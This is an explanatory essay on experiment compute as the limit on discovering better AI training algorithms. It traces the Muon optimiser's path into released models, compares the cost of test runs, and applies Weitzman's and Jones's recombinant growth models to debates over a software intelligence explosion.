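# Experiment compute as the bottleneck in discovering AI algorithms

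## How machine-learning ideas are tested and what the tests cost

Experiment compute is the computing power that AI developers spend on trial runs to find out whether a research idea works. Current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network text or other data, measures how badly the network predicts it, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers look for better ways to train networks, but they can seldom work out on paper whether a new method will help, so they test it by training a model with it. Each trial occupies expensive chips for minutes or for months, and a laboratory has a limited number of them.

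Companies also use the same chips for the training runs that produce models for release (training compute) and for running trained models to answer customers or write code for their own staff (inference compute). Company accounts rarely show experiment compute separately and usually include it, together with training compute, in research and development (R&D).

Researchers run these experiments to make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures this progress by how much training compute a given level of capability requires. One of its examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor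 of 700.

Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a project that came close to this. AI agents designed every experiment, but people chose the safety problem and wrote the scoring rule.

### One idea's route into released models

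Muon, an optimiser that appeared in 2024, was first tried in a toy test and later used to train some of the largest open models. An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured error into a change in the weights. AdamW, which had long been the standard optimiser for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon handles the weights of a layer together, as a matrix. Because a few directions tend to dominate the update, Muon evens it out so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction.

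The first tests of Muon were tiny. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures that a network sorts into classes. Muon cut the record time for training a network to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. On a small language model, it improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

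That second record belongs to a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors train a model with 124 million parameters on eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips until its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, falls to 3.28. The rules fix the target loss and the hardware, so very different ideas can be compared by training time alone. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in the second half of 2025, with Muon as one of a dozen or more changes.

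A gain at 124 million parameters may shrink or vanish in a model a thousand times larger. Researchers therefore next train models of increasing size, each once with the old method and once with the new, and plot loss against compute. If the new curve lies below the old one, the horizontal distance between them is the compute saved at equal loss, and the vertical distance is the improvement in loss at equal compute. A second paper with the title *Muon* (2025) reports both. Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of the compute that AdamW needed, and at equal compute its final loss was 2–4% lower. The compute saving grew slightly with model size.

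Bigger models also required changes to Muon. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models added weight decay, a small steady pull of every weight towards zero, and adjusted the size of the updates parameter by parameter. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) gives the reported result as twice the compute efficiency of AdamW. Tests at this stage cover more than loss. The laboratory also tried Muon for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, and it did about as well as AdamW on a public model.

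Developers then used Muon to train two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 in 2025 and DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists the Muon settings for both. Muon updates only part of a network, and AdamW usually still updates the layers that take in and output words. Because Muon is a method that succeeded, its history doesn't show how many rival optimisers researchers dropped after one test that used little compute, or after ten that used a lot.

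### Why researchers have to run the test

Theory is a good source of candidate methods, but it rarely predicts which ones will work. The loss at the end of a training run depends on how the method interacts with the data, the shape of the network, the length of the run and many settings, and no known formula predicts it. A mathematician may prove that an optimiser converges under simplified conditions, but the proof seldom shows whether using it to train a real language model would save a tenth of the compute or waste that much.

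A proposed refinement of Muon shows how a sensible argument can suggest an improvement. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) starts from the observation that weight decay now serves mainly to steer training and lower the loss. If so, its pull towards zero should weaken as the steps get smaller towards the end of the run, rather than stay constant. The paper builds this into a variant, Muon-SW, and reports that it substantially speeds up the training of models with up to 930 million parameters.

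Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on much smaller models, with at most 15 million active parameters. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the strength of the weight decay. When both methods shared the same settings, Muon-SW saved about a third of the compute (a factor of 1.52). When each method had its own best settings, the saving fell to a factor of 1.03, so about 90% of the advantage had come from poor tuning of the competing method. The remaining advantage seems real, since Muon-SW did better in all four pairs of runs from different random starts at the smallest size, and Xin found that the advantage grew with model size. The original claim may therefore hold up better at 930 million parameters than at 15 million, but only more runs at the larger size can show this.

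A fair test takes several runs, because both the new method and the old one need a search over settings. Researchers may have to repeat that search at the next size up. In Xin's experiments, a rule fitted on the two smallest sizes overshot the best setting for the third by 30 to 50%.

Theory is even less useful in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons step by step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, notes this lack of theory, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the successful attempts. The team had no better way to find good settings for each base model than to run several experiments.

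### What one test costs

Testing a machine-learning idea can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to hundreds of millions of dollars. At the low end, running eight H100s for 2 minutes and 20 seconds costs about 60 cents at $2 per chip-hour, the rate *Olmo 3* uses to calculate its own costs.

Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, falls in the middle of the range and is documented in unusual detail. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 3,534 training runs behind it. The smallest used less than one GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) and the largest more than five GPU-years. About 42% of the runs used less than a GPU-day each, and together they accounted for very little of the total compute. The 13% of runs that each took more than about a GPU-month used 89% of the compute, and just 19 runs used 30%. The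 number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a research programme uses, because thousands of small runs can use the same amount as one large run.

Only outside estimates are available for the largest runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in the industry, estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2024 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That run was for a model release, but it indicates how much computing power a near-frontier experiment (one close in size to the largest models of its time) would need.

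| Run | Chip time | Approximate cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, record pace of late 2025 | 8 chips for 2 min 20 s | $0.60 |
| Moshi, run of one GPU-day | 24 hours | $50 |
| Moshi, run of one GPU-month | 730 hours | $1,500 |
| Moshi, largest runs | more than 5 years | more than $88,000 |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining run at 32 billion parameters | 1.05 million hours | $2.1 million |
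| GPT-4.5, final run | 40,000–100,000 chips for 90–165 days | several hundred million dollars |

These prices are for single runs, and settling a question usually takes more than one. The agent-run safety project that Anthropic describes used about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours of work. The cost was low partly because the models were small, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells.

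Many runs also fail. In the Moshi logs, 1,472 of the 3,534 runs did, for reasons including bugs, bad settings and unpromising designs. Only four of the failed runs used more than a GPU-year, and failed runs and debugging together took less than 14% of the compute, which suggests that laboratories try to limit the compute that failures use. Design and tuning took 71%, and training the final versions took under 4%.

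### How laboratories divide their compute

Moshi was a new kind of model from a new laboratory, which probably raised the share of compute used for experiments. The Olmo 3 family is more conventional, but its experiments also used more compute than the final runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole project, of which 82.2% went to development: searches over settings, trials of data mixtures, failed runs and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). At $2 an hour, the whole project would cost roughly $17 million. The technical report gives a cost of $2.75 million for training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

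Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, where the final run is itself very large. It took more than 90% in every later stage, because their final runs are short and there are many candidate recipes. An earlier count for the same institute's models put development at about half of all compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the added stages, each of which has its own settings to search.

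For the companies at the frontier nobody outside has logs like these. The best-known figure is an estimate that Epoch AI made in 2025 for OpenAI's spending in 2024. It combined press reports on the company's finances with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train:

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| All R&D compute | $5 billion |
| of which final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
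| Inference | $1.8 billion |

About 90% of the R&D compute went to work other than the final runs. This estimate is uncertain, partly because the reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, which had to project the last quarter of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research that the company was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule to arrive at $2 billion for research in 2024. A different schedule would change the total, but hardly by enough to make the final runs a majority.

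A more serious difficulty is that the other 90% includes more than experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that it also covers producing artificial training data and training models that the company never released. The figure also measures spending, and because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run, experiments make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

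Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of that compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies behind the frontier can copy what has worked elsewhere, so one would expect them to need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the data don't support a general conclusion.

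Newer figures for the leading laboratories show how fast the totals are growing, but they do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. An earlier projection put its 2025 R&D compute at about $9 billion. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

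The division between research compute and inference compute is changing, because AI systems that do research run on inference compute. The chips that run an automated researcher are not available for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Such systems can run many tests. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun and published the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to find new ones. Anthropic writes that running an experiment in its own research now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute.

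If AI makes ideas easy to propose and code, testing them may become the bottleneck. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that the capacity to test new combinations of ideas ultimately limits economic growth. Whether experiment compute limits progress in machine learning in the same way depends on how many tests a good idea needs and how large those tests have to be.

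## Weitzman's model of growth by recombination

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) supposed that people make new ideas by combining old ones. He modelled this process on plant breeding, in which an agricultural research station crosses existing varieties to produce new ones, and every successful cross can become a parent of later ones. Earlier growth models had mostly assumed a formula linking research effort to new knowledge. Weitzman wanted to derive that formula from the way ideas arise.

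One of Weitzman's examples was Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of the lamp before one worked. As Matt Clancy notes in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the finished bulb then became a component of desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

### How fast the combinations multiply

If there are A existing ideas, each can pair with A − 1 others. The product A(A − 1) counts every pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is A(A − 1)/2. Ten ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500, so ten times as many ideas make roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

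If testing ideas required no resources, the number of ideas would eventually grow faster than exponentially. Clancy starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and those yield 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds. After that, the new ideas from each round far outnumber all the earlier ones combined.

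Now suppose testing a pair costs $1 million. The United States produced $21 trillion of output in 2020, so it could have paid for 21 million tests that year if it had spent on nothing else. The fifth round of Clancy's example produces 1.6 million new pairs, which could all be tested for less than a tenth of that output. The sixth produces 153 million, more than the economy can test. From then on, the number of tests it can pay for determines the pace of discovery.

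### Why the number of pairs drops out

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model compactly. In each period, H new pairs become possible, because recently found ideas can now combine with everything else. The economy has resources J for research and spreads them evenly, so each pair gets J/H. The function π gives the chance that a pair turns into a useful idea, given what researchers spend on it. The expected number of new ideas is the number of pairs times the chance for each:

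new ideas = H × π(J/H)

A pair that gets no resources has no chance of success. More spending raises the chance, but each extra dollar adds no more than the one before.

In the long run, H grows faster than J. Suppose the stock of ideas, A, grows by a constant fraction g each period. Each of the gA new ideas can pair with about A others, so H is roughly gA², which quadruples when A doubles. In Weitzman's model, J is a fixed share of the economy's output, and output cannot keep outgrowing the stock of ideas because ideas drive growth. So in the long run J at most doubles when A doubles, and the resources per pair, J/H, fall by at least half. As growth continues, J/H falls towards zero.

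When spending per pair is very small, only the start of the curve π matters, and there the curve is nearly a straight line. Its slope is π′(0), the gain in the chance of success from the first bit of spending. So π(J/H) is close to π′(0) × J/H. Putting this into the formula gives H × π′(0) × J/H, and H cancels:

new ideas ≈ π′(0) × J

The number of new ideas is now proportional to resources alone.

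To see how quickly this happens, suppose the chance of success is π(x) = 0.02 × (1 − e^(−x)), where x is the spending on a pair, measured in standard tests. The chance approaches 2% as x grows but never reaches it, and the slope at zero is 0.02. With resources worth 500 standard tests, the results are as follows.

| New pairs (H) | Tests' worth of resources per pair | Chance of success per pair | Expected new ideas |
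|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.99% | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.26% | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.19% | 9.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 9.95 |

The number of new ideas more than triples when the number of pairs rises from 100 to 500, but increases by less than half an idea when it rises from 5,000 to 50,000. The limit on new ideas is 0.02 × 500, or 10.

In the full model, research adds to output, and a share of output pays for more research. The result is steady exponential growth at a rate that depends on saving, the share of output spent on research, and π′(0), but not on the number of possible combinations. This formalizes Weitzman's main claim that growth is limited by the ability to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. The economy's processing capacity is the resources available for that work.

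### What the result depends on

The cancellation works only if the slope π′(0) is finite and above zero. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of spending, the first cent spent on a pair would be enormously productive. The number of new ideas would then be proportional to √(H × J), so four times as many pairs would give twice as many new ideas from the same budget. Extra ideas to test therefore stay valuable if researchers can learn a lot about each one for very little money.

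The opposite case is less of a problem for the model. If a pair needs some minimum spending before it has any chance of yielding an idea, spreading the budget evenly over too many pairs produces nothing. Sensible researchers would then fund some pairs adequately and leave the rest, so the number of new ideas would again be proportional to the budget. This is probably closer to machine learning, where a tenth of a training run often gives no usable result.

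The model also assumes that a constant proportion of pairs of ideas is viable, which Clancy calls a buried assumption. Ideas that are already elaborate combinations may be harder to combine successfully, or new tools may make good combinations easier to find. Weitzman explored such cases and found that growth can stop if combining gets harder and ideas matter enough for progress, and can become infinite if combining gets easier.

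Having many pairs of ideas to test also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to test them. Weitzman fixed the share spent on research, whereas Tsur and Zemel make research spending a choice within the model. They find that a constant share is best in the long run, but only for economies that start with enough capital and earn a high enough return on it. The others eventually stop doing research and stagnate, even if many pairs remain untried.

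### A laboratory with 100 techniques

A hypothetical laboratory knows 100 techniques and has tested none of their 4,950 possible pairs. It can run 500 tests a year, and one in 50 succeeds. Unlike the economy in the model, it gives each pair either a full test or none, and keeps the untested pairs for later.

In the first year the laboratory gains 10 techniques. Pairing each of them with the original 100 makes 1,000 new pairs, and pairing them with each other makes another 45. The laboratory has used up 500 pairs and gained 1,045, so the backlog grows from 4,950 to 5,495.

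| After | Techniques | Pairs tested so far | Backlog | Years needed to test the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 | 0 | 4,950 | 10 |
| 1 year | 110 | 500 | 5,495 | 11 |
| 5 years | 150 | 2,500 | 8,675 | 17 |
| 10 years | 200 | 5,000 | 14,900 | 30 |
| 20 years | 300 | 10,000 | 34,850 | 70 |

Suppose the laboratory acquires an AI system that can write out every pair, with working code, in an afternoon. The laboratory still gains 10 techniques a year. It would gain no more if the system went on to combinations of three, of which 100 techniques allow 161,700. If the laboratory doubles its tests to 1,000 a year, it gains 20 techniques. It also gains 20 if one test in 25 succeeds, or if each test needs only half the compute.

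The backlog of untested pairs grows whenever the number of known techniques is larger than the average number of tests per success. At a hit rate of one in 50, for example, the laboratory tests 50 pairs, on average, to find one new technique. If it already knows 100 techniques, the new one can be paired with each of them, which adds 100 pairs to the backlog.

At a hit rate of one in 1,000, the same laboratory would test its 4,950 pairs in about ten years and find about five new techniques. Those would add about 510 pairs, enough for one more year of testing, and then it would have almost nothing left to test. So a laboratory can run out of ideas while it could still run more tests, even when ideas come from recombination.

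### When only the best recipe counts

Weitzman counts useful ideas, and each success adds one to the stock. For many purposes, though, a person wants only the best idea. A light bulb is useful to someone who already has a candle mainly because the bulb is better.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, builds a model on this idea. He found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations play almost no formal part in Weitzman's growth rate. In his version, every combination is a recipe whose productivity is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Most recipes are bad, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. The economy uses the best recipe found so far.

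How fast the best recipe improves depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare. With an exponential tail, each additional unit of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. If the average draw is worth 1, the expected best of n draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The nth draw sets a new record with probability 1/n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. A new record beats the old one by 1 on average, because an exponential tail has the same shape from any starting point. The nth draw therefore adds 1/n to the expected best result, and these gains sum to roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. The total is about 7.5 for 1,000 draws and 9.8 for 10,000, so the extra 9,000 draws raise the expected best result by less than a third.

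Jones proves a version of the 1/n rule for records that holds for any continuous distribution, whatever its tail. After many draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about one divided by the number of draws. The laboratory with 500 tests a year can therefore expect about 0.7 new records in its second year and 0.1 in its tenth, compared with 10 new techniques every year under a constant hit rate.

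If the total number of tests grows exponentially, the best recipe improves only by a constant amount per year, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Jones restores exponential growth by letting the number of evaluated recipes grow much faster. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, since each ingredient can be included or left out. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and 20 make about a million, which raises the expected quality of the best recipe from 7.5 to 14.4. Doubling the ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, that quality does too.

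Testing about a million recipes at 500 a year would take about 2,100 years. The researchers in Jones's model avoid this problem because they spend their effort adding ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, but once researchers have added it, they learn the productivity of every recipe that contains it. Clancy reads this as a two-stage process in which researchers sort through all the possibilities at no cost and then spend money only on the promising ones. If every recipe needed a paid test, progress would slow down, because a budget can grow exponentially at best.

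Clancy calculates that 266 ingredients make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Going through that many recipes one by one seems infeasible. The search is easier if the searcher can predict which combinations are worth testing, and *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models AI as such a predictor.

How the best recipe improves also depends heavily on the assumed distribution, and Jones works this out for several distributions. In the last column of the table below, the number of recipes is 2^N and N grows exponentially.

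| Distribution of quality | Best of K recipes rises with | If K grows exponentially | If K grows combinatorially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick tail) | a power of K | exponential growth | explosive growth |
| Lognormal | exp(√log K) | growth at a falling rate | growth at a rising rate |
| Exponential | log K | constant yearly gains | exponential growth |
| Normal | √log K | shrinking yearly gains | exponential growth |
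| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log(log K) | shrinking yearly gains | constant yearly gains |

Clancy gives figures for the normal distribution. If the best recipe so far is one standard deviation above the average, finding a better one takes about six tries. At five standard deviations it takes more than three million.

The choice of units can move a field from one row to another. Machine-learning researchers usually state an improvement as a factor, such as half the compute for the same loss. If the logarithm of that factor has an exponential tail, the factor has a Pareto tail. If the number of tests grew exponentially, efficiency would grow exponentially too, while its logarithm would rise by a constant amount per period.

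Jones supports his choice of thin tails with evidence from patents. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, which uses a Pareto tail, implies that a constant flow of valuable new ideas is enough for steady growth. With thin tails, each new idea brings a smaller improvement, so steady growth needs a rising flow. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits the thin-tailed model better. But this evidence covers the whole economy and may not apply to neural networks.

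Machine learning partly fits both models. A laboratory trains its next release with the single best recipe it has. But a dozen or more separate, cumulative changes reduced the record time in the NanoGPT speedrun, which looks more like Weitzman's growing stock of useful ideas.

### From the model to machine learning

Weitzman was writing about whole economies. His terms carry over to an AI laboratory roughly as follows.

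| In the model | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Existing ideas (A) | Known techniques, such as optimisers, network designs, data mixtures and training objectives |
| A pair | Two techniques in one training recipe, such as Muon with weight decay |
| New pairs (H) | Combinations that a newly proven technique makes possible |
| Research resources, or processing capacity (J) | Experiment compute, and the research labour that goes with it |
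| Resources per pair (J/H) | Compute available for each candidate |
| Chance of success (π) | Hit rate at a given spending per candidate |
| Slope at zero (π′(0)) | Real improvements per unit of compute when candidates are plentiful |
| Output that pays for research | Revenue and investment that pay for chips |

Muon is an example of growth by recombination. Once experiments on small models had shown that it worked, other researchers could combine it with existing techniques, such as weight decay. That combination led to another candidate, Muon-SW.

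The table puts compute and labour in one row because the model has only one kind of resource. A laboratory needs both, and extra researchers cannot always make up for missing chips. If AI makes research labour very cheap, J becomes almost entirely experiment compute. Even then, generating ideas uses chips, because the AI systems run on them too. Suppose the laboratory with 100 techniques moves a tenth of its chips from testing to generating more candidates. It will run 450 tests instead of 500, find 9 techniques instead of 10, and have more untested candidates. The move helps only if the extra thinking raises the hit rate or reduces the compute each test needs.

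The model fits tests less well, because it has only one kind of test and the result is always right. Real tests differ enormously in how much compute they need, and one that needs little can mislead, as Xin's comparison of Muon-SW with untuned settings did.

False positives use up capacity. Suppose the laboratory's tests pass every real improvement but also 5% of the useless pairs. Out of 500 pairs, 10 real improvements would pass along with about 25 false ones. To tell them apart, the laboratory retests each of the 35 with ten times the compute. The retests would use as much compute as about 345 ordinary tests. If its budget had to cover both the screening and the retests, the laboratory could screen only about 296 pairs, and it would end the year with about 6 new techniques.

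However, one run can test several changes. The laboratory might put eight candidates into a single run and test them separately only if the run does better than usual. At a hit rate of one in 50, about 15% of such groups contain a real improvement. A group then takes 2.2 runs on average instead of 8, so 500 runs would cover about 1,800 candidates and find 36 techniques. This is the best case, in which useless candidates do no harm. In practice, a bad change often makes training worse and can hide a good one in the same run, and some changes help only when combined with others. Grouping probably saves fewer runs than in this best case, but it still allows a laboratory to test more ideas than it has runs.

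The most important difference is that Weitzman's research budget, J, grows with output, which is why his economy grows exponentially, while a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of tests each year. The laboratory with 100 techniques gains 10% in its first year by adding 10 more, but after ten years it has 200, and adding 10 is a gain of only 5%. The model therefore predicts steady additions and a falling growth rate when the stock of chips is fixed. This matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving algorithms without any additional chips.

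AI companies use revenue and investment to buy more chips, so their stock of chips can grow over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. Weitzman's assumption of a growing budget may therefore describe the industry reasonably well over five years, even if it fails for one laboratory over six months.

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each test needs. If each new technique cut that compute by 1%, the 10 techniques from the first year would let the same chips run about 553 tests in the second. The laboratory would then gain 11 techniques, and the yearly gain would keep rising. This works only if researchers keep testing at the same level of capability. If they use the saved compute to train larger and more capable test models, the number of tests stays the same.

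### How much machine-learning research is recombination

The model assumes that new ideas are combinations of old ones. There is decent evidence that this is true of inventions in general. Jones cites a study of US patents, which found that half of those in the 1800s were based on new combinations of technologies, compared with more than three quarters in recent decades.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly for machine learning in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*. Ramón Llull, a medieval philosopher, designed a device of rotating disks, each carrying a set of basic concepts. He believed that turning the disks through every combination would help people understand a field. The modern version has three disks, which hold themes such as efficiency, domains such as machine translation, and methods such as linear attention.

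To fill the disks, Zhao and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the titles and abstracts of 7,483 papers from six conferences held between 2022 and 2024. The model listed the elements of each paper and merged those with similar meanings, which left 682 themes, 633 domains and 866 methods. Taking one of each gives about 374 million combinations, or about 50,000 for every paper in the collection. Testing each combination for one GPU-day at $2 an hour would cost about $18 billion, more than three times OpenAI's estimated total spending on R&D compute in 2024. By this count, the field has far more combinations than it could ever test, though most are surely nonsense.

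Zhao and colleagues then ran two checks. In the first, Gemini took each paper's title and picked the elements that best captured it. It found at least one theme, one domain and one method for 99.5% of the papers. In the second, Gemini saw only the chosen elements and wrote five possible titles. The original title counted as reconstructed if the words it shared with at least one of the five made up 30% or more of the distinct words across the two titles. Two eight-word titles with four words in common would pass. Gemini reconstructed 16.4% of the titles, ranging from 19.9% at one language conference to 8.2% at a conference on learning theory.

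The 99.5% figure is weak evidence that machine-learning ideas are recombinations. The lists came from the same papers that Gemini later matched to them, so almost every paper was bound to fit. The instructions told Gemini to pick the most essential concepts from the lists and did not give "none" as an option. Many of the elements are also so broad ("reasoning", "efficiency", "LLMs") that any paper on language models would probably match some of them. A harder test would build the lists from 2022 papers and try them on 2024 papers.

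Some evidence suggests that such a test would give a lower figure. Zhao and colleagues compared the lists from one of the conferences across years and found a word overlap of only 0.09 between the methods of 2022 and 2024. New methods may have appeared in that time. But the extraction was also inconsistent. It found 153 methods in 1,031 papers from 2022 and only 54 in 1,931 papers from 2024, so some of the difference probably comes from how Gemini sorted and merged the terms.

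The 16.4% is harder to interpret. A title can fail because its author chose unusual words for an ordinary combination, or pass because two quite different papers share a few common terms. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same three elements can lead to very different papers. They also list kinds of work that the three disks don't cover, such as analysing why a known method behaves as it does or showing that a widely held belief is wrong. They think turning a combination into a particular research idea may still take creativity and judgement.

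They also had an AI model write new paper titles from randomly chosen elements. These were more varied than the titles from two earlier systems for generating ideas. On one measure of similarity to the titles that a major conference accepted in 2025, they scored slightly ahead of both earlier systems, but on another they scored far behind. Nobody ran the experiments, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of the ideas were good. Researchers also seldom publish combinations that failed, so we can't tell from published papers what share of all combinations would succeed. The laboratory with 100 techniques would never get through its backlog if one in 50 succeeded, but would have tested nearly everything after eleven years if one in 1,000 did.

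## The view that compute for experiments sets the pace

Weitzman's economy ends up with more candidate ideas than it can test, and many AI researchers think the leading laboratories are already in that position. Tom Davidson, who disagrees, summarizes their case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." A laboratory can learn to use its compute more carefully, but only up to a point, after which extra researchers add very little. The easiest improvements also come first, so later ones need more experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

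Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* similarly claims that laboratories now have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them what would happen if research labour suddenly became abundant. In the scenario, each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on extra chips.

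Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments waiting to run. Another listed many possible improvements, including to network design, data and optimisers, but said that testing any of them would still take compute.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one large past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
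|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth of progress, 2–2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly much more | 20 times over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, about 3 over 10 |
| 5 | no figure | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5–10 over 10 |

The five researchers disagreed mainly about how much compute laboratories now waste. The interviewers asked about four possible ways to save compute: removing bugs, designing experiments better, running smaller experiments wherever possible, and allocating chips and staff better. Researchers 1 and 5 expected savings of between 5% and 30% from each. Researcher 3 expected a factor of 2 to 5 from removing bugs, 2 to 4 from better design, 10 from smaller experiments, and 10 to 100 from better allocation. Researcher 4 thought that smaller experiments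 would help enormously and that allocation hardly mattered.

Among those who expected little from better experiment design, one said that near-perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another argued that skill in choosing experiments has an upper limit because the results are noisy. One researcher disagreed, arguing that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better researchers could run more experiments of that kind.

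Researcher 5 expected progress to go 3 to 10 times as fast, but the four savings this researcher listed multiply to a factor of 1.5 at most. The rest would have to come from faster thinking and coding, or from something not on the list. One interviewee, for example, expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would bring it sooner.

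Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional contacts, and the interviews took place before AI agents could do much research. One interviewee was glad to hear that others had named compute, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". That feeling is a reason to treat the agreement about compute with some caution.

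Within this range, ten years of progress would take five years at twice the usual speed and six months at 20 times. Someone can therefore believe compute is the main bottleneck and still expect a very large acceleration.

### Ege Erdil's argument

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the case against a software intelligence explosion in more economic terms in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Earlier work at Epoch AI had estimated how quickly software ideas become harder to find, and concluded that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. If the two inputs complement each other, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Further acceleration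 would then require making and installing more chips.

Proponents of this view rely partly on a match between two growth rates. Among the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. They also point out that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress.

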